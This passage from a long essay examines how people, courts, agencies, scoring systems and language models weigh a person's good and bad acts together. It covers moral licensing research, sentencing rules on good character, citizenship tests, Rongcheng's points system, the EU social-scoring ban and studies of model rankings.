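Johnson and Ahn come close to tallying the evidence for each view of mixed records. They compare their results with simple versions of utilitarianism, deontology and a character-based theory, and find that the character-based theory fits best. They acknowledge that more sophisticated versions of the other theories might also fit, and that the character-based theory is flexible because it depends on further assumptions about how people judge character.

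Their single scale from blame to praise also makes one of the rival views hard to test. Someone who thinks good done elsewhere can't cancel a wrong may blame Riley as much as before for the plastic and still praise Riley for the $9 donation. That person will probably choose a number closer to the middle, and so would someone who thinks the donation has reduced the blame. Johnson and Ahn could have told these two people apart by asking about blame for the plastic and praise for the donation on separate scales. Without that, partial offsetting is weak evidence that people think a good act reduces blame for a bad one.

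Taylor's case is more awkward for anyone who wants to judge each act on its own. Infidelity doesn't make a flight more harmful, and it is hard to see how it could make someone more to blame for flying. Someone who treats acts as evidence of character could defend participants for using what they knew about Taylor, but even on that view, the infidelity should affect blame for the flight only if it shows something about why Taylor flew.

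Wording also matters, because people don't always use "wrong" to mean "not permitted". For example, they may say that it is OK for a man on crutches to help somebody who has fallen over, but that he *should* not do it. In experiments from 2024 with 1,438 participants, a person's character predicted how wrong people said an act was, but not whether they said it was permissible. If this is right, asking people whether it was "wrong" for Mara to kill may partly measure what they think of her. Asking whether she was permitted to do it would be a safer way to find out what they think of the act.

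A clear result can show what defenders of each view have to explain, but it wouldn't settle which view is correct, since most people could be mistaken about how to judge a life. A defender of adding has to explain why repairing the damage you caused seems better than doing an equal amount of good somewhere else. Someone who thinks good deeds never reduce blame has to explain why Riley's $9 makes such a difference to people, and the answer may be that people are praising the donation.

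A philosopher can also try to explain an intuition away. Johnson and Ahn suggest that people judge character to find out who will cooperate with them in future. If blame mostly serves that purpose, we can explain why people blame an unfaithful traveller more without concluding that the traveller deserves more blame. But somebody choosing a business partner would also care about repaired harm and the order of events, so the same explanation could cast doubt on nearly every intuition in the table, not only those about character. A philosopher who uses it needs a reason to dismiss some intuitions and keep others.

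Johnson and Ahn's stories range from littering to fraud, and none is as serious as Mara's. Johnson and Ahn say it is unclear whether the same principles hold for murder, or whether someone can do so much harm that no later good restores their standing. They also suspect that judgments of character and punishment may differ in extreme cases. In the film *Sympathy for Mr. Vengeance* (2002), a man kidnaps a girl to pay for his sister's kidney transplant, treats her kindly and means to return her, but she dies by accident. Her father recognises that the kidnapper is a good man, but kills him anyway. If real people judge as the father does, we would learn little about what they think Mara deserves from how they rate her character.

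### Credits and credentials

*Self-licensing*, or moral licensing, is the claim that people behave worse after doing something good. It concerns conduct, whereas the licence problem concerns evaluation. A woman might be short with a waiter after a morning of volunteering without believing that the volunteering made up for it.

The modern research began with experiments that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic design. Some participants could first reject openly prejudiced statements, and then said whom they would hire for an imaginary job. Across three studies, these participants were more likely to express discriminatory attitudes than people in the comparison groups.

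Psychologists have two main explanations for results like these. The first is that a good act earns *moral credits*. People like to think of themselves as reasonably moral, and a good act can lift their self-image above the level they need to feel comfortable. They can then do something bad and still feel good enough about themselves. This is a little like the additive rule, except that people apply it to themselves and may not notice.

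On the second explanation, a good act provides *moral credentials*, which change how people interpret what they do next. Suppose a manager has just objected to a sexist remark. If he then hires a man over an equally qualified woman, he can tell himself that sexism had nothing to do with it, because he has shown that he isn't sexist. He doesn't think he is using up credit from the good act, since he doesn't think he has done anything bad.

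The two explanations predict different things about what the manager will do after objecting to the remark.

| What he might do next | Credits | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a man over an equally qualified woman | More likely | More likely |
| Hire an unqualified man over a qualified woman | No more likely | No more likely |
| Call in sick when he is only slightly unwell | More likely | No more likely |
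| Steal from the petty cash | More likely | No more likely |

A man's non-sexist credentials can help him only if the later act is ambiguous and related to sexism. His respect for women wouldn't make a theft look honest, for example. Credits apply to a wider range of acts, but even defenders of credits now think that people avoid obvious wrongs of the kind they have just condemned, because they would look like hypocrites. Some bad conduct may involve both mechanisms.

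Observers seem to make a similar exception for hypocrisy. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Daniel Effron and Monin, in which people were more lenient towards a wrongdoer with a good record if the wrong was ambiguous or of a different kind from the good acts, but condemned a blatant wrong of the same kind. This seems to conflict with Johnson and Ahn's finding that cleaning up plastic helped Riley more than an unrelated good act did. The order of the acts may explain the difference, because picking up litter after dropping it looks like regret, while dropping litter after a day of picking it up looks like hypocrisy. Johnson and Ahn raise this possibility but didn't test order and similarity together.

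### A shrinking effect

Monin and Miller found a large effect, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.87. When a group of laboratories repeated the research in 2016, the effect was still there but much smaller, with a *d* of 0.15. Psychologists usually report such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, or as Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same but corrects for small samples.

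If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.87 means that a random person from the group that did something good would behave worse than a random person from the control group about 73% of the time. With a *d* of 0.15, this falls to 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies, which should give a steadier estimate than any one of them. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an effect of *d* = 0.31. Effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. This is a warning sign because, if journals prefer positive results, combining published studies will overestimate the effect.

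Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019), reanalysed the moral licensing data using two methods of correcting for publication bias. One gave an effect size (*d*) of 0.18 and the other gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They thought the lower figure might be too low and the higher one too high, so a small effect is possible, but their work doesn't establish its size.

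Ferguson and colleagues found another problem with the earlier meta-analyses, which included a study only if its researchers had *predicted* licensing. The meta-analyses therefore left out many experiments of the same kind whose researchers expected the opposite, that people who do one good thing will do another. In one of these experiments, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood. Salespeople call this the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a bigger one.

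Three experiments with the same writing task produced different results. Participants wrote about themselves using words for moral traits such as "fair" and "generous". In one experiment, they then gave less to charity than a control group. In another, they behaved more helpfully. In the third, an attempt to repeat the first, the task made no difference.

| Source | Estimated licensing effect |
|---|---|
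| Monin and Miller, 2001 | 0.87 |
| Repeat by many laboratories, 2016 | 0.15 |
| Blanken and colleagues, 2015 | 0.31 |
| Kuper and Bott, 2019 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, 2024, without foot-in-the-door studies | 0.11 |

The effect behind the last figure varied across studies. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results from 31,242 participants and found reliable licensing, with an effect of 0.25, only when researchers measured bad behavior such as cheating. When researchers measured good behavior such as giving to charity, a good first act didn't reliably reduce it. In foot-in-the-door studies, a good first act increased good behavior, with an effect of 0.44 in the opposite direction from licensing.

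This result doesn't fit the credits or credentials theory very well. People usually judge a failure to help less harshly than a harmful act, and a failure to help is easier to explain innocently. Ferguson and colleagues therefore expected licensing to appear when people could do less good, but they didn't find it there. They conclude that current theories can't easily explain their results. They acknowledge that their method for deciding which acts are ambiguous was crude, and a better one might have given the theories more support.

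They also looked at what people do after behaving badly. In 132 results from 14,443 participants, people who had done something bad, or had recalled or imagined doing it, were somewhat more likely to do something good afterward (an effect of 0.27). Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable sign that one bad act leads to another. So there is at least as much evidence that people try to make up for bad acts as there is that they treat good acts as permission to behave badly. Johnson and Ahn's participants preferred the first of these habits.

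### Being watched

The most recent large meta-analysis may explain why some researchers find licensing and others don't. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 155 results from 115 studies with 21,770 participants. The overall effect was 0.21 before correction for publication bias and −0.08 after it. The negative value, if anything, suggests that people behave slightly better after doing something good.

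Rotella and colleagues then divided the studies by whether anyone could see what participants did.

| Who could see | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Other people in the room, but not watching directly | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Someone who saw or heard the participant's responses | 0.65 | 0.51 |

After correction, only the studies in which someone was clearly watching the participants gave much support to licensing. Their results were about nine times more probable if licensing happens than if it doesn't. In studies where participants were unobserved, the evidence leaned against licensing. It isn't clear how strongly, because the paper describes this evidence as moderate in its abstract but weak in its main results.

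Rotella and colleagues suggest that people behave worse after a good deed when someone is watching because it takes less to keep a good reputation than to earn one. Once an observer has seen you do something generous, you can be slightly less generous next time and still look like a good person. If nobody saw the first act, you have no such reputation to rely on. This would also help explain why replications so often fail, since psychologists have moved many of their experiments online, where participants sit alone. Before correction, the effect was 0.30 in person and 0.07 online.

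The estimate for watched participants is uncertain because it rests on 11 results and 546 people, and after correction the plausible range runs from 0 to 0.79. Studies were not randomly assigned to have watched or unwatched participants, so the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. Rotella and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for location and publication. They found no sign that licensing depends on how ambiguous the later act is, or on whether it is the same kind of act as the first. This is further evidence against the theory of credentials, which requires licensing to depend on both.

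If the reputation theory is right, good deeds should lead only to small lapses. Rotella and colleagues don't expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity, because a thief would lose the reputation that made the lapse safe. Somebody like Alexander's millionaire, who murders a man and donates enough to save a hundred lives, is reasoning from a principle, and these experiments are weak evidence that many people would accept it.

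Whether good deeds loosen someone's conduct may depend on who sees the record. Someone who marks their good and bad deeds in a private book, as users of the Chinese ledgers did every evening, may feel little temptation to slack off after a good week, and perhaps more if the neighbours could read the total. This is a guess from experiments in which participants did one task and then another, whereas a person who keeps a ledger for years might come to care about the balance for its own sake.

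## How courts, agencies and scoring systems weigh a person's record

A judge sentencing Mara must settle on one number of years and decide whether her ten rescues should change it. Officials who grant citizenship or public benefits also have to reach a single decision from a mixed record. Most of them follow written rules, few of which simply add up the good and the bad.

### Good character in English courts

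Judges in England and Wales begin with the offence, then consider the rest of the offender's life. Under the Sentencing Council's *Rape* guideline, the harm to the victim and the offender's culpability determine a starting point of between 5 and 15 years in prison. If the victim suffered severe psychological harm and none of the listed signs of greater culpability is present, judges start at 8 years and normally stay between 7 and 9. They start there regardless of previous convictions, then move up or down for other factors.

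Good character is one of these factors. The Sentencing Council's *M2 Good character* (2019) allowed judges to reduce a sentence for evidence such as charitable works. In April 2024, the Council revised this and several other factors to address equality and diversity. The current wording (Sentencing Council, 2019) doesn't mention charity and refers only to "a positive side to their character". A man who spends his evenings looking after his mother may be as kind as one who sits on the boards of three charities, but the board member will find it easier to collect letters about his good character.

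In both versions, good character is less likely to matter when the offence is very serious. Judges can also increase a sentence if the offender used his good character to commit or hide the offence. Suppose parents trust a football coach with their sons because he has volunteered at the club for years, and he abuses one of the boys. Under the additive rule, each year of volunteering would count in his favour, but an English judge could treat the reputation he built by volunteering as making the crime worse. This is consistent with the principle that a further good act should never lower a person's standing, because the judge would be penalising the coach for how he used his reputation.

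For rape, the Sentencing Council goes further and says good character should not normally carry significant weight or justify a reduction. In a case reported in Counsel's *Attorney General's Reference (No 115/2014)*, a judge had taken three years off a rapist's sentence to reflect his courage in pleading guilty or his previous good character. The Court of Appeal held this was a mistake and raised the sentence from seven years and two months to ten years.

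English practice resembles the rule that caps credit for good acts, but improves on it by giving those acts less weight as the offence gets worse. Under a fixed cap, someone who has made a hundred rescues can paralyse a man in an assault and stay in good standing. Under the English approach, her rescues might help her after a minor fraud but hardly at all after the assault. The drawback is that a rescue's value then depends on the crime a judge is weighing it against.

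### How earlier crimes count

Under section 65 of the Sentencing Code, an English court must treat a relevant previous conviction as an aggravating factor if it can reasonably do so, considering what the earlier offence was and how long ago it happened. The Sentencing Council regards earlier convictions mainly as evidence of trends in someone's offending, and possibly of how the offender responded to earlier sentences. Earlier offences normally matter more if they resemble the current one, and all matter less as time passes. A long gap between offences may show that the offender tried to stop.

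This is close to the view that acts are evidence of character. The Council says judges should take "a rounded view" of earlier crimes, and it explicitly rejects adding them up. If judges did add them up, enough convictions for shoplifting would eventually weigh as much as one for a serious assault. The Council points out that a long list of convictions might instead be a sign of a problem such as addiction, which treatment in the community could deal with better than prison.

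The Council gives two reasons for sentencing first-time offenders more leniently. These offenders are less likely to reoffend, and people normally consider them less blameworthy than someone who has committed the same crime several times. Duus-Otterström, who tends to think that past offences don't make a new one more serious, could accept the first reason but not the second.

Judges also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. If they have already lengthened a sentence because of an earlier conviction for breaching a court order, they shouldn't lengthen it again because the offender has a history of ignoring court orders. Anyone who scores both acts and traits risks the same mistake, for example by giving Mara points for ten rescues and then more points for the courage they reveal.

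### The sentencing of Rajat Gupta

Federal judges in the United States start by adding up points for the offence. They combine the total with the defendant's criminal history to find a sentencing range in months, as *Fifty Shades of Gray* explains. A single factor can dominate the total. For a fraud defendant named Olis, the size of the loss raised the range from 15–21 months to 292–365 months. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges have had to consider these ranges but may sentence outside them.

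Rajat Gupta, a director of Goldman Sachs, passed confidential information about the company to the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, who traded on it. In June 2012, a jury found Gupta guilty of conspiracy and three counts of securities fraud. According to Midpage's *United States v. Gupta* (2012), he had 28 points under the federal sentencing guidelines, which gave a range of 78 to 97 months. The guidelines also count past crimes, so someone with 28 points and the worst category of criminal record would have faced 140 to 175 months. But the calculation gave Gupta no credit for his history of charitable work, which Quimbee's *United States v. Gupta* notes.

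Judge Jed Rakoff sentenced Gupta to 24 months, less than a third of the guideline minimum. He thought the guideline range didn't reflect the case, because most of the points came from money that Rajaratnam and his fund had made. He saw Gupta's main wrong as betraying his duty to Goldman Sachs, not defrauding investors directly. National Law Review's *Judge Rakoff and the Emperor's New Clothes* (2012) called the judge's criticism of the guidelines the most remarkable part of the ruling.

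In *Sentencing Memorandum and Order*, Rakoff also considered Gupta's life as a whole. He wrote that he had never encountered a defendant whose history suggested such devotion to other people, but that the picture darkened when he considered the offence. He didn't think Gupta needed prison to keep him from reoffending, but he thought other executives might need the threat of prison to deter them.

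The Gupta case shows that a judge may give weight to a good record, but not how much Gupta's charity reduced his sentence. The sentence was 54 months below the bottom of the range, but Rakoff had already rejected the range for a different reason, and might have gone well below it for a defendant who had never given anything away.

### Good works after the 2025 amendments

When Rakoff sentenced Gupta, the federal guidelines still contained section 5H1.11, a policy statement under which charity, public service and similar good works were not ordinarily a reason to depart from the sentencing range, though a judge could make an exception. In *United States v. Mehta*, the defendant faced 18 to 24 months. After three days of emotional hearings, including tributes from people who knew him, the judge concluded that his case met every test for this "discouraged" departure.

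That policy statement is no longer part of the guidelines. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025) describes the old procedure, in which judges calculated the range, considered departures from it, and then considered broader factors set by Congress. The Sentencing Commission removed the second step, along with its policy statements on defendants' personal characteristics, effective 1 November 2025. Judges had already mostly stopped using departures. In fiscal year 2024, according to the National Law Review, they relied on the broader factors to sentence outside the range in 32% of cases and on departures in 4%.

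The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix B Part III* describes the change as intended to be neutral in its outcomes, and the Commission's *2025 Simplification Summary Chart* (2025) confirms that judges may consider everything they could before. Judges can still reduce a sentence because of a defendant's charity. The guidelines no longer discourage this, so each judge has to decide how much charity should count.

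### An Australian dispute about moral accounting

In New South Wales, the law lists 22 aggravating and 14 mitigating factors, including good character. Judges combine them by "instinctive synthesis", considering everything together without having to disclose exactly how they weighed each factor. Justice McHugh of Australia's High Court wrote in *Ryan v R* (2001), in a passage reproduced by NJCA, that "Sentencing is not a mathematical process". He may well be right, but this method makes consistency difficult to check. If two judges give different sentences for similar records, it is hard to tell whether they used different rules or applied the same rule differently.

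The majority in *Ryan* held that a court must give good character some weight, though perhaps very little. Two other judges thought a court should be free to give it none, and considered Ryan's good character completely outweighed by offences that had continued for years, involved numerous victims and exploited the power of his position. The majority's requirement is hard to enforce. In 2020, the state's appeal court upheld a sentence by a judge who had considered the offender's good character but refused him any leniency for it.

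Most members of the NSW Sentencing Council, the state's official advisory body on sentencing, would abolish good character as a mitigating factor. The Council's *Good character at sentencing* (2025) argues that good character is vague, that it predicts reoffending poorly, and that hearing about it can retraumatise victims. Wealthy and well-connected offenders also find it easier to get impressive references. The majority's main objection of principle is that reducing a sentence for good deeds is "an unjustified form of moral and social accounting".

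The majority would still let courts hear that an offender has a steady job or is likely to reform. It therefore separates predicting what someone will do from rewarding him for what he has done. It would also keep the lack of previous convictions as a mitigating factor, because courts can establish this objectively.

Two members of the Council, Felicity Graham and Richard Wilson, disagreed. They argue that judges should sentence "the whole person", and that an offence may be less blameworthy if it was out of character, for example because the offender acted under exceptional pressure. A court could treat the pressure itself as a reason for leniency without deciding whether the offender was a good person, which weakens their argument about pressure. Graham and Wilson add that poor people can show good character too, through honesty or looking after their families. But they accept that judges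 should be able to give good character no weight.

The New South Wales government proposed abolishing good character as a mitigating factor for every offence, according to a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, *NSW reforms to abolish good character as sentencing mitigating factor*. After opposition in the upper house, it accepted a bill limited to sexual offences. Tasmania released a draft bill in June 2026 that would exclude good character for serious offences generally. In *Next steps in reforming ‘good character’ references*, Barnett (2026), the state's attorney-general, defended the bill on the grounds that earlier good conduct doesn't diminish the harm of a serious crime. This is true, but defenders of mitigation can agree, since they claim only that the offender is less to blame or deserves less punishment. The Tasmanian bill would also apply to parole, where excluding good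 character is harder to justify, because a parole board has to predict how a prisoner will behave and may need to know how he behaved before.

### Citizenship and good moral character

An immigrant applying for United States citizenship must show "good moral character". The test usually covers the five years before the application, or three for some applicants married to citizens, but officials may look further back. Some acts disqualify an applicant outright, and in other cases officials weigh the applicant's good and bad conduct together.

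| What is in the record | Effect on the application |
|---|---|
| A murder conviction at any time | Permanent bar |
| A conviction for an "aggravated felony" on or after 29 November 1990 | Permanent bar |
| Most drug offences, or lying under oath to gain an immigration benefit, within the period | Bar until the applicant has a clear period |
| Certain other unlawful acts within the period | Bar unless there were extenuating circumstances |
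| Everything else | Officials weigh it |

This is a version of the rule that puts some wrongs in a class no good act can outweigh. If a court convicted Mara of murder, she could never become a citizen, no matter how many people she had rescued. But "aggravated felony" also includes tax evasion that costs the government more than $10,000. A conviction for evading $10,001 of tax would therefore bar her permanently too, while a conviction for evading $9,999 might only delay her. It is hard to believe that this line separates the wrongs good works can make up for from those they can't, even if the law may have to draw a line somewhere.

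Before 1990, officials treated the fixed bars as a minimum and weighed good and bad evidence about applicants who were not barred, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Announces Changes to Good Moral Character Standard for Naturalization Applicants*. Congress then expanded the bars. Afterwards, officials generally accepted that applicants had good moral character if they had committed no disqualifying offence, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Updates Policy Assessing Good Moral Character*.

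In *Restoring a Rigorous, Holistic, and Comprehensive Good Moral Character Evaluation Standard* (2025), USCIS, the agency that decides naturalization applications, began requiring officers to consider applicants' positive contributions as well as the absence of wrongdoing. According to Ogletree Deakins, these contributions include community involvement, family responsibilities, education and paying taxes. Officers may also count lawful conduct against an applicant. The agency's examples, listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new rigorous standard to evaluate good moral character for naturalization*, include habitual traffic infractions and aggressive solicitation.

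Giving credit for paying taxes differs from how we scored Mara. It may suit a test that, as Fredrikson reports, compares applicants with "average citizens of the community", since average citizens mostly do their duty and rarely rescue anyone. But under that standard, it is odd to require evidence of positive contributions from people who have done nothing wrong, because many average citizens would struggle to produce any. The agency lists what officers must consider but not how much each item counts, so two officers could reach opposite decisions about the same record.

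### Rongcheng's points

The Chinese city of Rongcheng has used a system much closer to the additive rule. A report from the city, reproduced by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), describes an office of eight people that started each of 740,000 adult residents with 1,000 points. Residents lost five points for a traffic ticket. They gained five for a minor award and 30 for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act, so a city-level award offset six traffic tickets. They could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity.

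Points determined a grade from triple A down to D. Residents with triple A could rent public bicycles without a deposit, received about $50 off their winter heating, and got better terms on bank loans. Most people had an A, according to Econlife's *China's Social Credit Score Programs* (2018). Drunk driving put a resident straight into grade C, whatever their points, because officials considered it too dangerous to offset, though they added up nearly all other acts.

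The office's deputy director stressed that it changed scores based only on officially documented facts. This protected residents from malicious gossip, but undocumented acts of kindness earned nothing. Mara would have had 1,300 points before the killing if she had received a city award for each rescue, but 1,000 if she had gone home each time without giving her name.

Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises research on a similar system in a place it calls Meritown, where every adult also started with 1,000 points. The researchers studied Meritown's 2019 rules and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

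Beijing does not assign citizens individual scores, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse*, although people outside China often believe that each citizen has a single national score. The article calls many English-language accounts wildly inaccurate. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2021) describes a system with thousands of separate documents, large regional differences and no clear definition of "credit". Backer (2025) calls the system a "fetish object" into which societies poured their hopes and fears. A central guideline issued in March 2025 contains 23 measures and is meant to unify the rules, according to ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025* (2025), a vendor's page.

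Some national measures address a single wrong without totalling a person's good and bad acts. Chinese courts, for example, keep a list of people who ignore valid judgments, and restrict their luxury travel and expensive purchases until they pay. A debtor can't get off the list by donating to charity, but he can get off it by paying, however badly he has behaved elsewhere.

### The European ban on social scoring

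Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that score people since 2 February 2025. On 4 February, the European Commission issued non-binding draft guidelines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Authorities have been able to fine offenders since August 2025.

As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban requires someone to sell or use an AI system that evaluates people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known or inferred personal characteristics. The score must then lead to at least one of two kinds of bad treatment:

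- **Unrelated context.** The person does worse in a part of life unrelated to the one the data came from.
- **Disproportion.** The treatment is unjustified or too harsh for what the person did.

The ban covers companies as well as governments, as Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* notes. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports one of the Commission's examples, an insurer that uses people's spending and other financial information to decide who can buy life insurance. Some credit scoring remains lawful, so a bank may still be able to use someone's loan repayments to decide whether to lend to them again.

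An AI system that worked like Rongcheng's would probably meet the first condition, because a traffic ticket could affect the terms of a bank loan. If it gave the bottom grade to every resident with a single late library book, it would probably meet the second too. But the Act applies only to AI systems, so this ban would not cover a clerk who calculated the same scores by hand.

The first condition resembles the local theory of desert, which holds that a bad driver may deserve a fine but not an expensive mortgage. The second resembles the retributivist demand that punishment be proportionate to the crime. Neither requires working out what a person deserves over a whole life. A system that tried to give people the level of well-being they deserved overall would very likely violate the first condition.

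The resemblance is only partial, because the first condition concerns where information comes from, not what anyone deserves. Freshfields points out that the ban also aims to prevent social control, and someone could support it for that reason without believing in desert. Because the ban covers only unfavourable treatment, it does not clearly stop good acts in one part of life from making up for bad acts in another. A system that gave only rewards would be harder to classify, because people without a reward would still do worse than people with one.

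The first condition conflicts more directly with the view that acts are evidence of character. Suppose a nursery uses an AI system to rate job applicants, and the system lowers one man's score because he boasted on a pet owners' forum about kicking his dog. A defender of the evidence view could say that his cruelty is relevant to whether he should look after children, while a regulator might say that the forum and the job are unrelated contexts. The nursery loses little by ignoring the forum if Doris is right that most traits are tied to narrow circumstances, but it may miss a useful warning if people have broader traits than he thinks.

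## How language models judge people with mixed records

A nursery that used an AI system to rate job applicants would need to know how the system combines one person's good and bad acts. Most research on the moral views of language models doesn't show this, because the models choose between single acts. Zhang and colleagues asked ten leading models to compare people who had each done two things, and checked whether the answers followed from the same models' ratings of each act alone.

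### From single acts to two-act records

The experiment began with 229 short descriptions of acts, about two-thirds of them from published psychology research. The acts cover five areas of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model labelled each act on a five-point scale, from extreme wrong (poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer) through minor wrong (punching a friend during an argument), neutral and minor virtue (returning a lost wallet with the cash inside) to extreme virtue (suffering severe burns to save a stranger from a fire). Three people also labelled the acts, and their median label matched the model's for 207 of the 229.

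In the first stage, each model saw two people at a time, with one act each, and had to choose which was morally better. It never saw the labels. Zhang and colleagues turned these choices into *Elo ratings*, a method from chess. Every act starts at 1000. When two acts with ratings R₁ and R₂ meet, the expected result for the first is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

If the first act wins, it gains 32 × (1 − p) points, where p is its predicted chance of winning, and the second act loses the same number. If both acts are rated 1000, each has an even chance, so the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. An act gains more points for beating a higher-rated act than for beating a lower-rated one.

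Such ratings only show how an act compares with the others in the pool. An act rated 1000 isn't necessarily neutral, and no rating shows whether a person is in good standing.

For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues chose 20 acts, four from each area: an extreme wrong, a minor wrong, a minor virtue and an extreme virtue. They combined every pair of acts from different areas into a profile of one person, making 160 profiles. Each model made 1,200 choices between profiles, and the profiles received Elo ratings as in the first stage. The two stages together produced 29,134 choices.

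### Almost a sum

If a model judged people by adding up their acts, a profile's rating would rise in step with the sum of its two acts' ratings. The ratings mostly followed this pattern, with the sums explaining 73% of the variation in profile ratings on average and between 56% and 80% for individual models.

This is less informative than it sounds, because almost any rule that counts both acts would fit about as well. Averaging would fit exactly as well, since every profile contains two acts, so each average is half the sum and the ranking stays the same.

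Zhang and colleagues also found that differences between people shrank when acts were combined. When the sums for two profiles differed by 100 points, the profiles themselves differed by about 86. The rating method causes a little of this shrinkage. A simulated judge who always added perfectly produced a gap of 97, and correcting for that raised the models' figure to 89. All ten models stayed below 100 after the correction. But the shrinkage is weak evidence against adding, because a model that added up acts would also produce smaller gaps if it chose more randomly when considering four acts instead of two.

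### Extra weight for heroism

A better test is to compare profiles with nearly the same sum. One group combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong. For example, a person might have suffered burns while pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car, and also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. The other group combined two minor virtues, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich and reminding a waiter about an unpaid bill.

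The acts in the first group totaled 2,119 points on average and those in the second 2,120, so a judge who added up the points should have rated the groups alike. But the first group, whose profiles had an extreme virtue, averaged 1,098, which was 35 points higher than the second group's 1,063. The effect is modest, since by the Elo formula a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. It appeared in all ten models, and in an older and much smaller one that Zhang and colleagues tested separately.

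They recalculated the premium in several ways.

| Calculation | Premium |
|---|---|
| Original comparison | 35.0 |
| Using people's labels instead of the model's | 36.9 |
| Leaving out acts that people labelled differently | 40.6 |
| Leaving out acts that won or lost every comparison | 42.6 |
| Allowing a curved relationship between sums and profile ratings | 35.4 |
| Comparing only profiles whose sums differ by 20 points or less | 40.1 |

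The fourth row matters most because it leaves out the heroic acts, which may be underrated. An act that wins every comparison may be far better than its rating can show. If the premium came only from underrated heroic acts, leaving them out should have reduced it, but it grew.

All these calculations use the same 20 acts, and another 20 might produce a larger or smaller premium. Some of the labels are also strange. One "minor wrong" is offering sex in a gay bar to anyone who buys you a drink, which many people wouldn't consider wrong. One "minor virtue" is volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic. The labels alone can't explain the premium, because the comparison uses each model's own ratings of the acts.

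The small number of acts makes another result hard to interpret. Profiles that included an act of loyalty or disloyalty scored about 10 points higher than their sums predicted, and profiles that included an act of kindness or cruelty scored about 9 points lower. The extreme act of loyalty was issuing thousands of documents to protect persecuted people and physically stopping their deportation, which most people would admire for reasons other than loyalty.

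On the negative side, people with two minor wrongs ranked above people with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue. This suggests that a small kindness does little to raise the ranking of someone who has done something terrible. But the sums in these two groups were less closely matched, so extra weight for the extreme act may not fully explain the difference.

Giving extra weight to extreme acts fits the view that acts are evidence of character. It also fits a cruder habit of judging people by whatever stands out most. We can't predict from either explanation how the models would judge Mara, because her rescues and her killing are all extreme.

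### Ten models and 25 people

Zhang and colleagues gave 25 people a questionnaire that included ten of the comparisons. In five, one profile's acts were much better in total, for example two extreme virtues against two minor ones. People chose the profile that the models rated higher 91.2% of the time. The other five compared an extreme virtue and a minor wrong with two minor virtues. All ten models rated the same profile higher in each of these five, but people agreed with the models in only 62.4% of their choices, which isn't reliably different from an even split.

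Such uniformity matters if many people consult models. If people's friends divide as the participants did, about 62% will name one of two such candidates as the better person and 38% will name the other. Anyone who asks several friends will probably discover that reasonable people disagree. Someone who asks several chatbots that all lean the same way may never discover this, and the second chatbot will seem to confirm the first. Employers who used different models to screen applicants could also reject the same people for the same reason, at least where the law on social scoring allowed such screening.

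Uniformity can be good. We want judges to give similar sentences for similar crimes, and we would want models to share a leaning if it were correct. But nobody has shown that the models' shared leaning is correct, and a mistake that every model makes won't cancel out when people compare their answers.

Models and people also differ less than they appear to in these figures. Each person answered each question once, whereas a model's rating combines many choices. If we combine people's answers too, they look just as uniform, because a majority favoured the same profile as the models in all five of the harder comparisons. A fairer test would give each model the same ten questions many times.

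The correlations between models are better evidence. Across pairs of models, ratings of the 160 profiles had an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Much of this comes from similar ratings of the single acts. But when a profile scored higher or lower than its sum predicted in one model, it tended to do so in the others, with an average correlation of 0.57. The models therefore combine acts in partly similar ways.

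### Rankings that go round in circles

Elo ratings can't show whether a model's choices are circular. If a model prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Ana, each of them wins once and loses once. All three finish close to 1000 and look equally good.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked directly for circular rankings. They gave five models groups of seven wrongful acts, each breaking a different moral principle, and asked which act was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They used six groups, ranging from more to less serious, and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 answers.

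Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" to measure how strongly a model favored each answer without asking it repeatedly. They then applied three tests to each set.

| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking of the acts, with at least a 50% probability of choosing the worse-ranked act in every pair | 36 of 60 |
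| Strict | The same, with at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixed | Probabilities that could come from drawing at random from several rankings, none of them circular | 13 of 60 |

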